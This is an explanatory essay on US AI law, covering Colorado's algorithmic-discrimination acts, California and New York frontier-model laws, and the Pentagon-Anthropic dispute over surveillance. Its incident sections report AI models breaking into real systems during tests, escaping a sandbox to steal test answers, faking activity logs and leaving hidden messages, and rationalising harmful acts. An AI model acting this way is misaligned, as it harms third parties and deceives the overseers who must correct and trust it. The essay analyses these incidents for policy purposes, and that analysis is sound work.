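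The law often asks people to act on uncertain predictions, and reasonable care does not require those predictions to be right. The act also gave companies some protection in suits by the attorney general, the only official who could enforce it. A court would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had met the act's specific requirements. A company also had a defence if it found and fixed a violation through testing, user feedback or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognised framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. These protections made compliance more predictable, mostly by letting companies show that they had followed a procedure, but the procedure would still have produced measurements that many companies otherwise never make.

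### The suit that paused the act

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. They could not agree on how to change it, and postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court over the act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the company's constitutional claims that the act violated free speech, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied equal protection. On speech, xAI argued that Colorado was making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, 2026).

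In claiming that the act is vague, xAI disputes that a definition based on existing law gives companies fair notice. According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, the company complained that the act did not adequately define "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" and so invited arbitrary enforcement. The complaint about "algorithmic discrimination" is only partly fair, because the act defined the term by referring to discrimination law, which has decades of precedent, though the reference was open-ended. The complaint about "historical discrimination" is stronger, because the act used that term in an exclusion without explaining it.

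Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, and the court allowed it. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex, and by exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity.

The first argument does not account for the word "unlawful". Companies had to guard only against impacts that some other law already prohibited, so the act did not itself require equal outcomes. But if the Constitution forbids the government to make employers act on unintentional disparities, as the department has since suggested in its Title VII opinion, then the laws Colorado's definition referred to are vulnerable too.

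The second argument is more specific to Colorado. Although the exclusion did not protect a company from Title VII, it treated some uses of race and sex more favourably than others because of their purpose. A court might have struck down the exclusion and left the rest of the act in force.

Enforcement stopped before any judge had ruled on these arguments. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered that companies would face no penalties or investigation for violations occurring up to 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's coming request for an injunction. The order followed a joint motion by xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Because the parties agreed to the pause, it is little evidence of whether the act was constitutional.

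### The replacement

State senators introduced the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 1 May, twelve days before the session ended. Its lead sponsors included Robert Rodriguez, who had also sponsored the 2024 act. Polis signed it on 14 May, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of algorithmic discrimination | Yes | None |
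| Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | Yes | None |
| Impact assessment | At least yearly | None |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Principal reasons and the system's role | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
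| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Rule for dividing liability between developer and deployer | None | By relative fault, under existing discrimination law |

The new act also drops legal services from its list of important decisions. It covers a system only if the system's output affects the outcome, while the 2024 act also covered systems whose output could affect it.

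The new act is more demanding about human review in one respect, because it specifies what a proper review involves. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. This may be the most useful provision in either act for the applicant who typed her name in lower case, since a person who saw that factor would probably ignore it. But she would have to ask for the review, and the employer no longer has to tell her the principal reasons for her rejection. She also cannot use the right of correction to change her score, because that right excludes opinions, predictions and scores.

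The 2026 act goes back to existing law on discrimination. Developers and deployers can both be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes for a decision that an automated system materially influenced, and courts must divide fault between them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Lin had to use the law of agency to decide whether a vendor could be liable at all. Colorado's legislators addressed that question directly, though a developer can be liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. A contract between the two cannot make one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts, although either may buy insurance.

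The federal government continued to campaign against the 2024 act after its repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

### Two closer ties to existing law

Some Colorado legislators wanted to go further, with a "technology-neutral" bill that failed in 2025. It would have replaced the 2024 act's special duties with existing anti-discrimination law, applied to AI as to any other tool. Companies would not have had to write assessments or make predictions, but applicants would have had to suspect discrimination and sue without being told that software had scored them. The 2026 act adopts much of this approach but adds a notice requirement.

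Texas also kept a separate AI rule but tied it to intent. Governor Greg Abbott signed the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in June 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The act forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show that intent.

The Texas act is narrower than Colorado's 2024 definition because it requires both a breach of existing discrimination law and intent to discriminate. A Texas employer that gave its model applicants' race and told it to reject one group would violate the act. An employer whose model learned by itself to reject people who move often would not violate it, even if rejection rates differed greatly by race and the employer had no good reason for the rule. Investigators could still use that difference as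 evidence of intent alongside other evidence, such as an email showing that a manager chose the variable because of whom it excluded. A rejected applicant could also try a disparate-impact claim under employment law, but not under the Texas act.

The Texas rule is easier to follow, since a company knows its own intentions better than it can predict how a court will view business necessity. But the rule gives the company little reason to measure its model's effects.

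### Will companies still test?

Civil rights and labour groups had defended the 2024 duties because people who lose a job or a flat because of an algorithm rarely learn enough to sue, so the groups wanted companies to find the problem first. Businesses objected to the cost and to legal duties whose limits they could not predict. The sponsors presented the 2026 act as a settlement. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) says it enacts many recommendations from the governor's task force. According to Reed Smith's *Colorado Legislature Kicks Off CAIA Rewrite Race* (2026), supporters told a Senate committee that the rewrite had taken six months and hundreds of hours, and had involved an unusual range of participants.

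One argument for the settlement is that the liability terms may lead companies to test even though the act does not require it. A vendor that can no longer make its customers pay for its mistakes has more to lose from a biased product. If a court has to divide the fault, it will look more favorably on a vendor that tested carefully and warned the hospital about the older nurses than on one that did neither, and less favorably on a hospital that ignored the warning.

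Other parts of the act weaken that incentive. The 2024 act required developers to disclose "known or reasonably foreseeable" limitations and discrimination risks to their customers. The 2026 act requires them to disclose only known ones, so a vendor that never tests has less to disclose. It also removes the presumption of reasonable care and the defence for companies that found and fixed their own violations, along with the duties these softened. A test that finds a disparity could also become evidence against the company that ran it, unless privilege protects the results, as it did for Workday. Large vendors with many customers will probably test anyway, because a single lawsuit could cost them far more than testing, but small ones may decide not to.

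The outcome also depends on how many people sue, because the attorney general can no longer act on a failure to assess or report. He can enforce the notice, correction and review duties, but until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. Legislators set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The act also requires him to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what companies must tell people after an adverse decision. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that he had scheduled a hearing on the proposed rules for 26 October. If the rules require employers to name the factors that counted against an applicant, more people will be able to tell whether they have a claim.

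## Frontier AI laws that ask whether a human would have committed a crime

Colorado's legislators defined AI risk through discrimination law, but legislators who wrote rules for frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems, drew on criminal law. For some harms, their test was whether the model's conduct would have been a crime if a human had done the same thing.

State Senator Scott Wiener put the test of whether a human would have committed a crime into SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the next month. Wiener's narrower SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the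 three enacted laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### From any serious crime to four crimes

The list of relevant crimes changed considerably across drafts and bills. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes a June draft that covered only serious or violent felonies. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. New York's first RAISE bill, as published by the New York State Senate, had almost the same wording. SB 53, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, names only four crimes, and New York adopted California's definition when it amended its act in March 2026 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

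| | SB 1047 as passed | RAISE Act, original bill | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and crimes, $500 million in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| Crimes | Any in the Penal Code requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Any in the penal law requiring the same | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
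| Human involvement in the crime | Limited oversight | No meaningful intervention | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Covered without a crime | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Weapons of mass destruction | Expert-level help with such weapons; cyberattacks; evading control |
| Other harms of similar severity | Yes | No | No |

SB 53's shorter list is easier to apply, but it leaves out some obvious crimes. Suppose an AI agent that runs warehouse robots starts a fire to hide an error in its stock records, and the fire destroys $1.5 billion of goods without hurting anyone. Arson is a Penal Code crime, so SB 1047 would have covered the fire. SB 53 probably doesn't cover it, because the agent destroyed the goods rather than stealing them.

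SB 53 also leaves out manslaughter. Suppose an agent sets drug doses for a chain of hospitals, and an error that any competent pharmacist would have caught kills 60 patients. A human who was grossly negligent in the same way could be charged with involuntary manslaughter, which would have met SB 1047's requirement for criminal conduct. SB 53 requires conduct that would be murder or assault if a human had committed it, and a careless mistake is normally neither.

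SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not specify whose definition of each crime applies, and California and New York define some of them differently. Recklessly injuring someone is assault in New York, but recklessness alone is not enough in California. An agent that recklessly injured 60 people might therefore meet the definition in New York but not in California, although the two statutes use the same words.

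SB 53's clauses on weapons and loss of control do not require a crime, so a developer can apply them without consulting the Penal Code. The cyberattack clause is in the same sentence as the four crimes and, like them, covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, but the human-crime test does not apply to it. SB 53 also does not define "cyberattack". An engineer would probably include any hostile intrusion, while a lawyer might start from the computer-crime statutes and ask whether the access was unauthorised.

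### The missing state of mind

All four of SB 53's crimes have a mental element. Murder requires malice, and theft generally requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property. But the statute refers only to "conduct" that a human might have committed, without specifying the imagined human's state of mind.

Suppose a company's AI payment agent misreads a spreadsheet and sends $1.2 billion of customers' money to strangers, who spend it. If a court assumed that the imagined human had a guilty mind, this accident would be theft, and so would every other large misdirected payment. If the court required the model itself to have a guilty mind, a developer could argue that software has no mind, and the crime clause might never apply.

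A more workable reading treats the model's behaviour as evidence, much as jurors infer a defendant's intent from what the person did, wrote and tried to hide. On this reading, the misread spreadsheet is an accident, but it would be theft if the agent had forged invoices and deleted the records afterwards. This keeps the distinction between a crime and a mistake without requiring anyone to decide whether a machine can really intend anything.

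The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 referred to conduct by a human "with the requisite mental state", which suggests that a court should assume that the hypothetical human had the guilty mind the crime requires. The bill that passed and SB 53 both omit those words. A court could read the omission as a change of meaning, or it could decide that the drafters removed the words because they thought them unnecessary.

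When developers assess their models, they are the first to decide whether a human who acted the same way would have committed a crime. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) reviews the incidents they report, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty, which would bring the question before a judge. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services reviews incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A criminal court is unlikely to settle the question, because nobody is on trial for the hypothetical crime.

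Another 2025 California law addresses a related problem in ordinary lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) explains that a defendant may not argue in its defense that AI caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the claim, and AB 316 does not establish intent for the purposes of SB 53.

### Theft, trading and the single incident

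SB 53 applies most clearly to a large fraud. For example, an agent in charge of a manufacturer's purchasing, with no employee checking its work, might invent a supplier, forge its delivery records and get the company to transfer $1.2 billion to an account the agent controls. The loss would exceed $1 billion, and a human who did this would have committed theft by false pretences. A developer that could foresee a material risk of such a fraud would have to treat the risk as catastrophic. If an employee had directed the scheme, the condition that the agent act without human oversight would probably not be met, though police could charge the employee.

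Agents at a dozen investment firms could respond to the same signal by selling the same bonds within a few seconds, causing pension funds to lose $2 billion even though every trade was lawful. None of SB 53's clauses would cover this, because the agents stole nothing, attacked no computer and did not escape anyone's control. If they had sold shares instead, the loss would not count as property damage, because both states exclude falls in the value of equity. Kolt and colleagues warn about this kind of case, in which actions that are harmless when humans take them become harmful at the speed and scale of AI.

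Proof that the agents had manipulated the market might not change the answer, because market manipulation is not one of SB 53's four crimes. California prohibits it in its Corporations Code, so SB 1047's test, which was limited to the Penal Code, might not have covered it either. SB 1047 also covered other grave harms "to public safety and security", but a lawyer could dispute whether a bond crash is one. The EU's definition of systemic risk, which does not require a crime, might fit better.

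A third agent steals $100 million from each of twenty banks over six months. Every theft is a crime and the total is $2 billion, but no single theft reaches $1 billion. The drafting history suggests that SB 53 would not treat the thefts as a single incident. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 expressly counted cyberattacks over "multiple related incidents", and the passed bill referred to a "series of cyberattacks", but legislators left such phrases out of SB 53 the following year. Since SB 53 does not define "incident", one could still argue that twenty thefts by one model following one plan are a single incident.

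Drafters need a rule for which losses to count together, or every developer would eventually pass $1 billion through unrelated small frauds. But agents can repeat a successful method with little effort, so a faulty model may well cause many medium-sized losses. A definition that added together losses from the same model and the same fault would handle the case of the twenty banks better, and an engineer could usually apply it.

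### Public information and federal activity

SB 53 does not count risk from information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" outside a foundation model. If foundation models counted as sources, each developer could claim this exclusion by pointing to its rivals' chatbots. The exclusion is sensible for a model that repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook. It should not cover a model that collects steps from fifty papers, corrects the errors and tells a novice why the last batch failed, since no public source contains that advice in similar form. SB 1047 was stricter in one respect, because it excluded information only if an ordinary person could reasonably get it. Under SB 53, a developer could rely on a public paper that almost nobody would find.

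The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exclusion for lawful federal activity among the exemptions that legislators added to meet opponents' concerns. When a military agency uses a model in an operation that could kill hundreds of people, the risk counts only if the operation is unlawful. The exclusion does not cover state and local agencies. Congress could enlarge it by authorising new activities. A developer that supplies a model for classified work may be unable to check whether the work is lawful.

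### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, several companies' models broke into real computer systems during tests. Four of these incidents involved Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. In each, the model was doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, which meant breaking into a fictional target to find hidden information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

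Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. The model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

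The Mythos 5 case shows how hard it is to establish a model's state of mind. In July Anthropic reported that the model had believed it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had said. Its researchers had rerun the model from points midway through the attack, changing the evidence about whether the systems were real. Clearer evidence that they were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incident to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

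Jurors would face a similar problem with a security tester who claimed to believe that a client had authorised an attack. A tester who honestly believed this is not a thief, but the claim is less convincing from one who explained away every warning sign. Anthropic could also replay the event with one fact changed, which no court can do with a human suspect. Even with full access to the model, however, the company needed more than a month to correct its first account. Its report also uses "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task, whereas the criminal law generally requires a conscious disregard of risk.

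SB 53's cyberattack clause makes most of this unnecessary, since it requires no crime. The incidents caused far less than $1 billion in damage and hurt nobody, but they still matter because the definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that has not happened. A developer assessing Mythos 5 should ask what the model could have done with a package that thousands of companies install every day. If there is a foreseeable and material risk of losses above $1 billion, that risk is catastrophic even though the actual break-in was small.

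### What companies must report

SB 53's duty to report incidents works differently. It applies to four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

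The first three categories require actual harm. This was partly a late concession, as legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly committee. The deception category excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in the four cases, so they probably did not fit that category either.

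In a larger incident in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to their test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that California, New York or Illinois law required a report. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but that the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest element to establish, because nobody was injured and the financial loss was limited.

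KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better, because the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking.

On 10 August a Cal OES official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation, which OpenAI had chosen to allow. Mission Local reports that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The faked logs are much stronger evidence of deception than anyone outside the company had in July. Their late discovery supports Arnold and Llerena's earlier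 objection that companies need only report an incident if it meets the definition, but officials might need the report to find out whether it does.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A rule requiring companies to report any serious computer intrusion that would be a crime if a human committed it would therefore have covered the hack, but a rule based on actual death, injury or billion-dollar losses did not. SB 53's crime clause requires both a listed crime and enormous harm, so it covers less than either condition would alone.

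Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident, and he is probably right, at least about reporting. The bill would have required companies to report events that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm through, among other things, a critical failure of technical controls. A model that breaks out of a sealed environment and into another company would probably qualify. New York's first bill had a similar rule. Its sponsor's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the rule could include "events that haven't yet led to harm" (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). New York replaced that rule too when it adopted California's definitions.

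There is a reasonable case for a narrow reporting duty. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident, and a small office could miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones. But the report is short, requiring the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena propose a wide trigger for light reports like these and narrower triggers for more burdensome duties. Companies could also batch less urgent incidents into periodic reports.

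The Anthropic cases strengthen the argument for that proposal. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found the first three only by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and that review missed the fourth. The public learned of the break-ins because Anthropic chose to look for them and publish what it found. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, but a reporting duty that mostly applies only after deaths or a billion-dollar loss produces little such evidence.

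The law does provide one earlier source of information. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). These summaries are confidential and depend on the developer's own judgement of what is catastrophic. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

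### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the person or company giving the orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* summarises their argument from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Employees who commit crimes on their boss's orders are still responsible for them, which makes it harder for bosses to profit by delegating illegal work. Delegating that work to an AI agent with no duty to obey the law would remove this check.

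The proposal would do more than SB 53 in several of the invented cases. A law-following agent would refuse to steal $100 million from the first bank, so nobody would have to decide whether twenty thefts make one incident. It would also refuse to set fire to the warehouse, even though arson is not on SB 53's list. The proposal would cover small crimes as well as catastrophic ones.

It would not stop the lawful bond sales. The proposal limits an agent's loyalty to its user by forbidding illegal acts, so it leaves lawful but harmful instructions to other safeguards. Legislators could pass new laws as such harms appear, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will simply adapt to superintelligence.

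Obeying the law also depends on getting the facts right. Early in its attack, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the malicious package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated. A rule against illegal acts would also have prohibited publishing the package, but the same faulty reasoning could have led the model to decide that the rule didn't apply. Anthropic also reports that another model, Claude Fable 5, rationalised price-fixing in a business test after earlier describing the practice as unethical. Developers would have to train agents to apply the rules honestly as well as to know them.

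### A federal standard

Congress has not replaced the states' definitions. In September 2026, Mission Local noted that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. One option is to make SB 53 the national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposed this in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), objecting that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a system already in use.

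Under SB 53, large developers break the law if they do not follow the safety framework they publish, but they decide what that framework promises. SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A federal law that copied SB 53's definition would therefore also need to specify what a company must do once a risk meets that definition.

If the federal government adopts an incident-reporting standard, New York's regulator may let developers follow it instead of the state's, provided it is at least substantially equivalent. If the federal standard later falls below that level, the regulator must withdraw its approval, and the state's reporting duty applies again.

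## The Pentagon's "any lawful use" standard and Anthropic's refusal

SB 53 does not count risks from lawful federal activity, and in early 2026 the Pentagon sought a similar limit in its contracts with AI companies. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every contract for AI services let his department make "any lawful use" of the models. (The Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) This is a nearly pure law-based definition, because a use is off limits only if some other law forbids it. Anthropic accepted most of what the department wanted but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, even where the law permitted them.

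### How the dispute began

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the department's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they had never allowed the two excluded uses. The department had not treated those limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

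That autumn the two sides began discussing a new military platform, and the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that the two threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

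He excluded the two uses for different reasons. He accepted that weapons that select and attack targets without a person may one day be vital to defence, but he thought current models were too unreliable to control them, and he offered to help improve them. His main objection to mass domestic surveillance is that it is incompatible with democratic values, which would still apply if the model worked perfectly.

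### From harmless records to a profile

Amodei's example of such surveillance is a hard case for a law-based definition of AI risk, because each step may be legal even when the target, such as a nurse, is not suspected of anything.

1. She installs a weather app that contains a data broker's code, and the broker receives her phone's location throughout the day. One broker, X-Mode, paid developers to include such code in their apps and sold the data to US military customers, according to ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), which two civil liberties groups filed in support of Anthropic.
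2. The department buys the broker's data. If it had demanded a week of her location history from her phone company, it would have needed a warrant under *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had been buying location data from US phones for two and a half years by January 2021, maintains that *Carpenter* does not address purchases.
3. The department buys internet traffic records, which can reveal the websites she visits, and collects her public social media posts.
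4. An AI model joins the records. The location trail has no name attached, but the phone spends its nights at one address and its working days at a hospital, and public records supply the rest. The trail also includes a union meeting, a mosque and a lawyer's office.
5. The department repeats the process for everyone in the data.

Given enough time, an analyst could always have done the fourth step for one person. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, argues that agencies didn't do it to everyone mainly because of the cost. An AI model removes most of that cost. The post suggests that a model could read a whole database of messages and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

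No federal statute clearly treats combining lawfully bought records as a separate search that needs a warrant. The purchase is the step most open to legal challenge. In *Carpenter*, the Court emphasised how cheaply the government could compile a detailed record of anyone's movements, and a judge could apply the same reasoning to bought data. But *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) points out that no independent court had ruled on such purchases by March 2026. For now, the practice counts as lawful partly because nobody has successfully challenged it.

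The negotiations reportedly broke down over this kind of data. In *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, Bang and Gallagher cite a New York Times report that Anthropic would let the National Security Agency (NSA) use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), but objected to its use on bulk unclassified commercial data about Americans. The company was therefore willing to help with surveillance that Congress had authorised, but not with a practice Congress had left largely unregulated.

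### Which rules the department can change

Several laws and policies do limit the department, but it can rewrite some of them itself.

| Rule | What it limits | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches; untested for purchased data | The Supreme Court, by reinterpreting it |
| Stored Communications Act (1986) | Demands for data from communications and computing providers, but not purchases from brokers | Congress |
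| FISA (1978) | Surveillance and searches for foreign intelligence; does not explicitly cover purchases | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333 | Intelligence work in general, including much that FISA does not cover | The president |
| Intelligence community framework on commercial data (2024) | Collection of sensitive personal data | The Director of National Intelligence |
| Department Manual 5240.01 (2016) | The department's intelligence work involving Americans | The department, with the attorney general's approval |
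| Department Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Autonomous weapons | The department |

The internal rules are also loose. Under the manual, the department may deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans, including anything on sale to the public, if it reasonably believes it needs the information for one of its functions. The weapons directive requires designs that let commanders use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department decides what is appropriate. General laws on armed force apply to autonomous weapons, but the anonymous writers found no statute specifically about these weapons.

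Government lawyers also interpret these rules, sometimes in secret. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Office of Legal Counsel approved warrantless surveillance of Americans in memos that the government later withdrew. People who never learn that they have been profiled cannot challenge it, and even those who suspect surveillance have struggled to sue, because the government argues that they cannot show it happened to them or that a trial would reveal state secrets.

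### The case for leaving the limits to law

The government's main argument is that it should decide how the military uses AI, rather than the company that supplies it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not a software company's executives. Kolt and colleagues' argument from legitimacy supports the same conclusion. Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

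The department also had a practical complaint. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its exclusions, which no commander under attack would want to do. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei had confirmed to the department that the company did not object.

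Some outside experts partly agreed with the Pentagon. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security calls it "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control within the law, but regrets the lack of clear, current rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the department's existing policies are sufficient and that the dispute had more to do with personalities and politics.

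Congress has considered government purchases of personal data, unlike the lender's rejection of people who type in lower case. In 2024 the House passed a bill on these purchases, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but it failed in the Senate, as Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon's Fight With Anthropic* reports. A defender of the Pentagon can fairly say that opponents of the purchases had their chance to change the law. But the failure of a bill that passed one chamber is poor evidence that the public approves of profiling everyone, especially since the executive branch has never published its legal reasons for thinking the purchases constitutional.

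The charge that Anthropic's refusal amounted to a veto is also overstated. A supplier that declines to sell for some purposes leaves the buyer free to go elsewhere. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, and the department found another within hours.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes", but in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) it claims the same two exclusions as Anthropic, plus a third covering high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI saw no contradiction, because the department had told it that mass domestic surveillance was already illegal.

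The first version of the contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws and orders. This might not have protected the nurse, because the department could argue that its manual constrained what it did with her data. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the wording left legitimate questions about how AI might enable legal surveillance, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* (2026).

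On 2 March OpenAI published additional terms that prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through the "procurement or use" of personal data bought from companies. It also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a new agreement. OpenAI presented the new terms as a clarification, but they would have added little if existing law had clearly prohibited profiling people with purchased data. The company had therefore in effect accepted part of Anthropic's argument.

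Laperruque, who works for CDT, finds two gaps in the new terms. First, they cover only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the purchase included data on nearly a million Americans, and the military could describe their inclusion as incidental. Second, the terms may not cover analysis, because the government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data and not searching it afterwards. The reference to "use" of purchased data should help. A search for the nurse by name looks deliberate, but it is less clear whether the terms cover a model that ranks every phone in a region by how suspicious its movements are and happens to flag hers.

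OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. It runs the models on its own cloud service with its own safety filters, and employees with security clearances help oversee their use. The anonymous writers reply that software in the cloud could steer a weapon remotely, as a human drone pilot does. They think the filters could enforce OpenAI's exclusions only if the company is allowed to block some lawful uses. If it is, OpenAI has kept the kind of control that the department refused to let Anthropic keep.

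### The law at signing or the law as it changes

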